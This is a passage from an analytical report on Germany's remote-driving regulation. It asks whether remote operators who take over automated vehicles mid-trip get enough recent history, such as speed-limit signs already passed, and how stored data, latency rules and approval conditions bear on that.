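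Vehicles that endanger or obstruct traffic are an exception. The keeper's staff must remove them from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using stored driving data. This makes sense for a car blocking a busy junction, but when the operator is under the most pressure, they may not get the vehicle's history until after the decision is made.

The rules on stored data do not remove the need for a display of the vehicle's recent history. Only the Federal Motor Transport Authority and the competent local authority may use the data that the regulation requires vehicles to store, and only to check compliance with the approval. This appears hard to reconcile with the supervisor's duty to investigate from stored driving data. A company that wanted to show operators the last few minutes of a drive would be safer keeping a separate record for that purpose, subject to data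 protection law.

The vehicle should have much of the information a remote operator needs. To be approved, its ADS must recognise speed limits, roadworks, police signals and narrow stretches where oncoming traffic has to share its lane. The pilot-car roadworks fit that last description almost exactly. An ADS that meets the requirement would have the main facts for a status display, but it is required only to drive accordingly, not to share those facts with the operator.

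### What a German remote driver must see

A separate regulation, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), has covered remote driving since 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. The law firm CMS, in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, describes it as a national framework for trials on public roads.

The regulation specifies the live view in detail. For cars and vans, the forward picture must span at least 210 degrees from side to side, and the driver must not be able to switch off the sound from around the vehicle. The screen must show at least the stopping distance, the vehicle's lane and path, and the current delay, all of which concern the present or the next few seconds.

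Under the regulation, if the picture and the driver's command together take more than 0.2 seconds, the system must calculate a lower speed at which the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds. For example, a vehicle going at 50 km/h covers about 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so if the delay is 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h to cover the same distance. The regulation has no comparable rule for a speed limit sign that the vehicle passed before the driver connected, though missing the sign could add 20 km/h to the vehicle's speed.

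Before driving begins, the system must pass a diagnostic check, the connection must work, and the vehicle must be in an approved area or on private premises. The remote driver has to log in, be fit to drive and confirm readiness. None of these checks requires the driver to know what happened earlier in the trip. After a minimal risk condition, remote driving may resume only once someone has identified and fixed the cause, but this rule does not cover signs of trouble before the stop.

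Two broader requirements offer a better legal argument for showing past signs. The workstation must provide the information necessary for the driving task ("notwendigen Informationen"), and the system as a whole must enable the driver to obey traffic rules. A driver who takes control 240 metres after a temporary 30 km/h sign can't reliably obey it without being told about it. The Federal Motor Transport Authority may attach conditions to a vehicle's approval at any time, so it could require a status display without a new law.

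The need for recent history would vary between services. BASt's examples include delivering car-sharing vehicles and moving goods between depots. A remote driver who drives the whole way sees every sign and needs little added history. But one who takes over mid-trip, either at a shift change or from an ADS for a difficult stretch, hasn't seen the earlier signs. Drivers' compulsory training has to cover situation awareness and taking over and returning control, but it can't tell them which signs the vehicle has passed on a particular trip.

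The regulation also requires each keeper to have independent researchers study how remote driving affects road safety and the driver, and whether the regulation's requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For a vehicle registered on the regulation's first day, that would be December 2028, about two years before the regulation expires. Researchers could use these studies to compare drivers who are shown past signs with drivers who aren't, early enough for the results to influence the next version of the rules.
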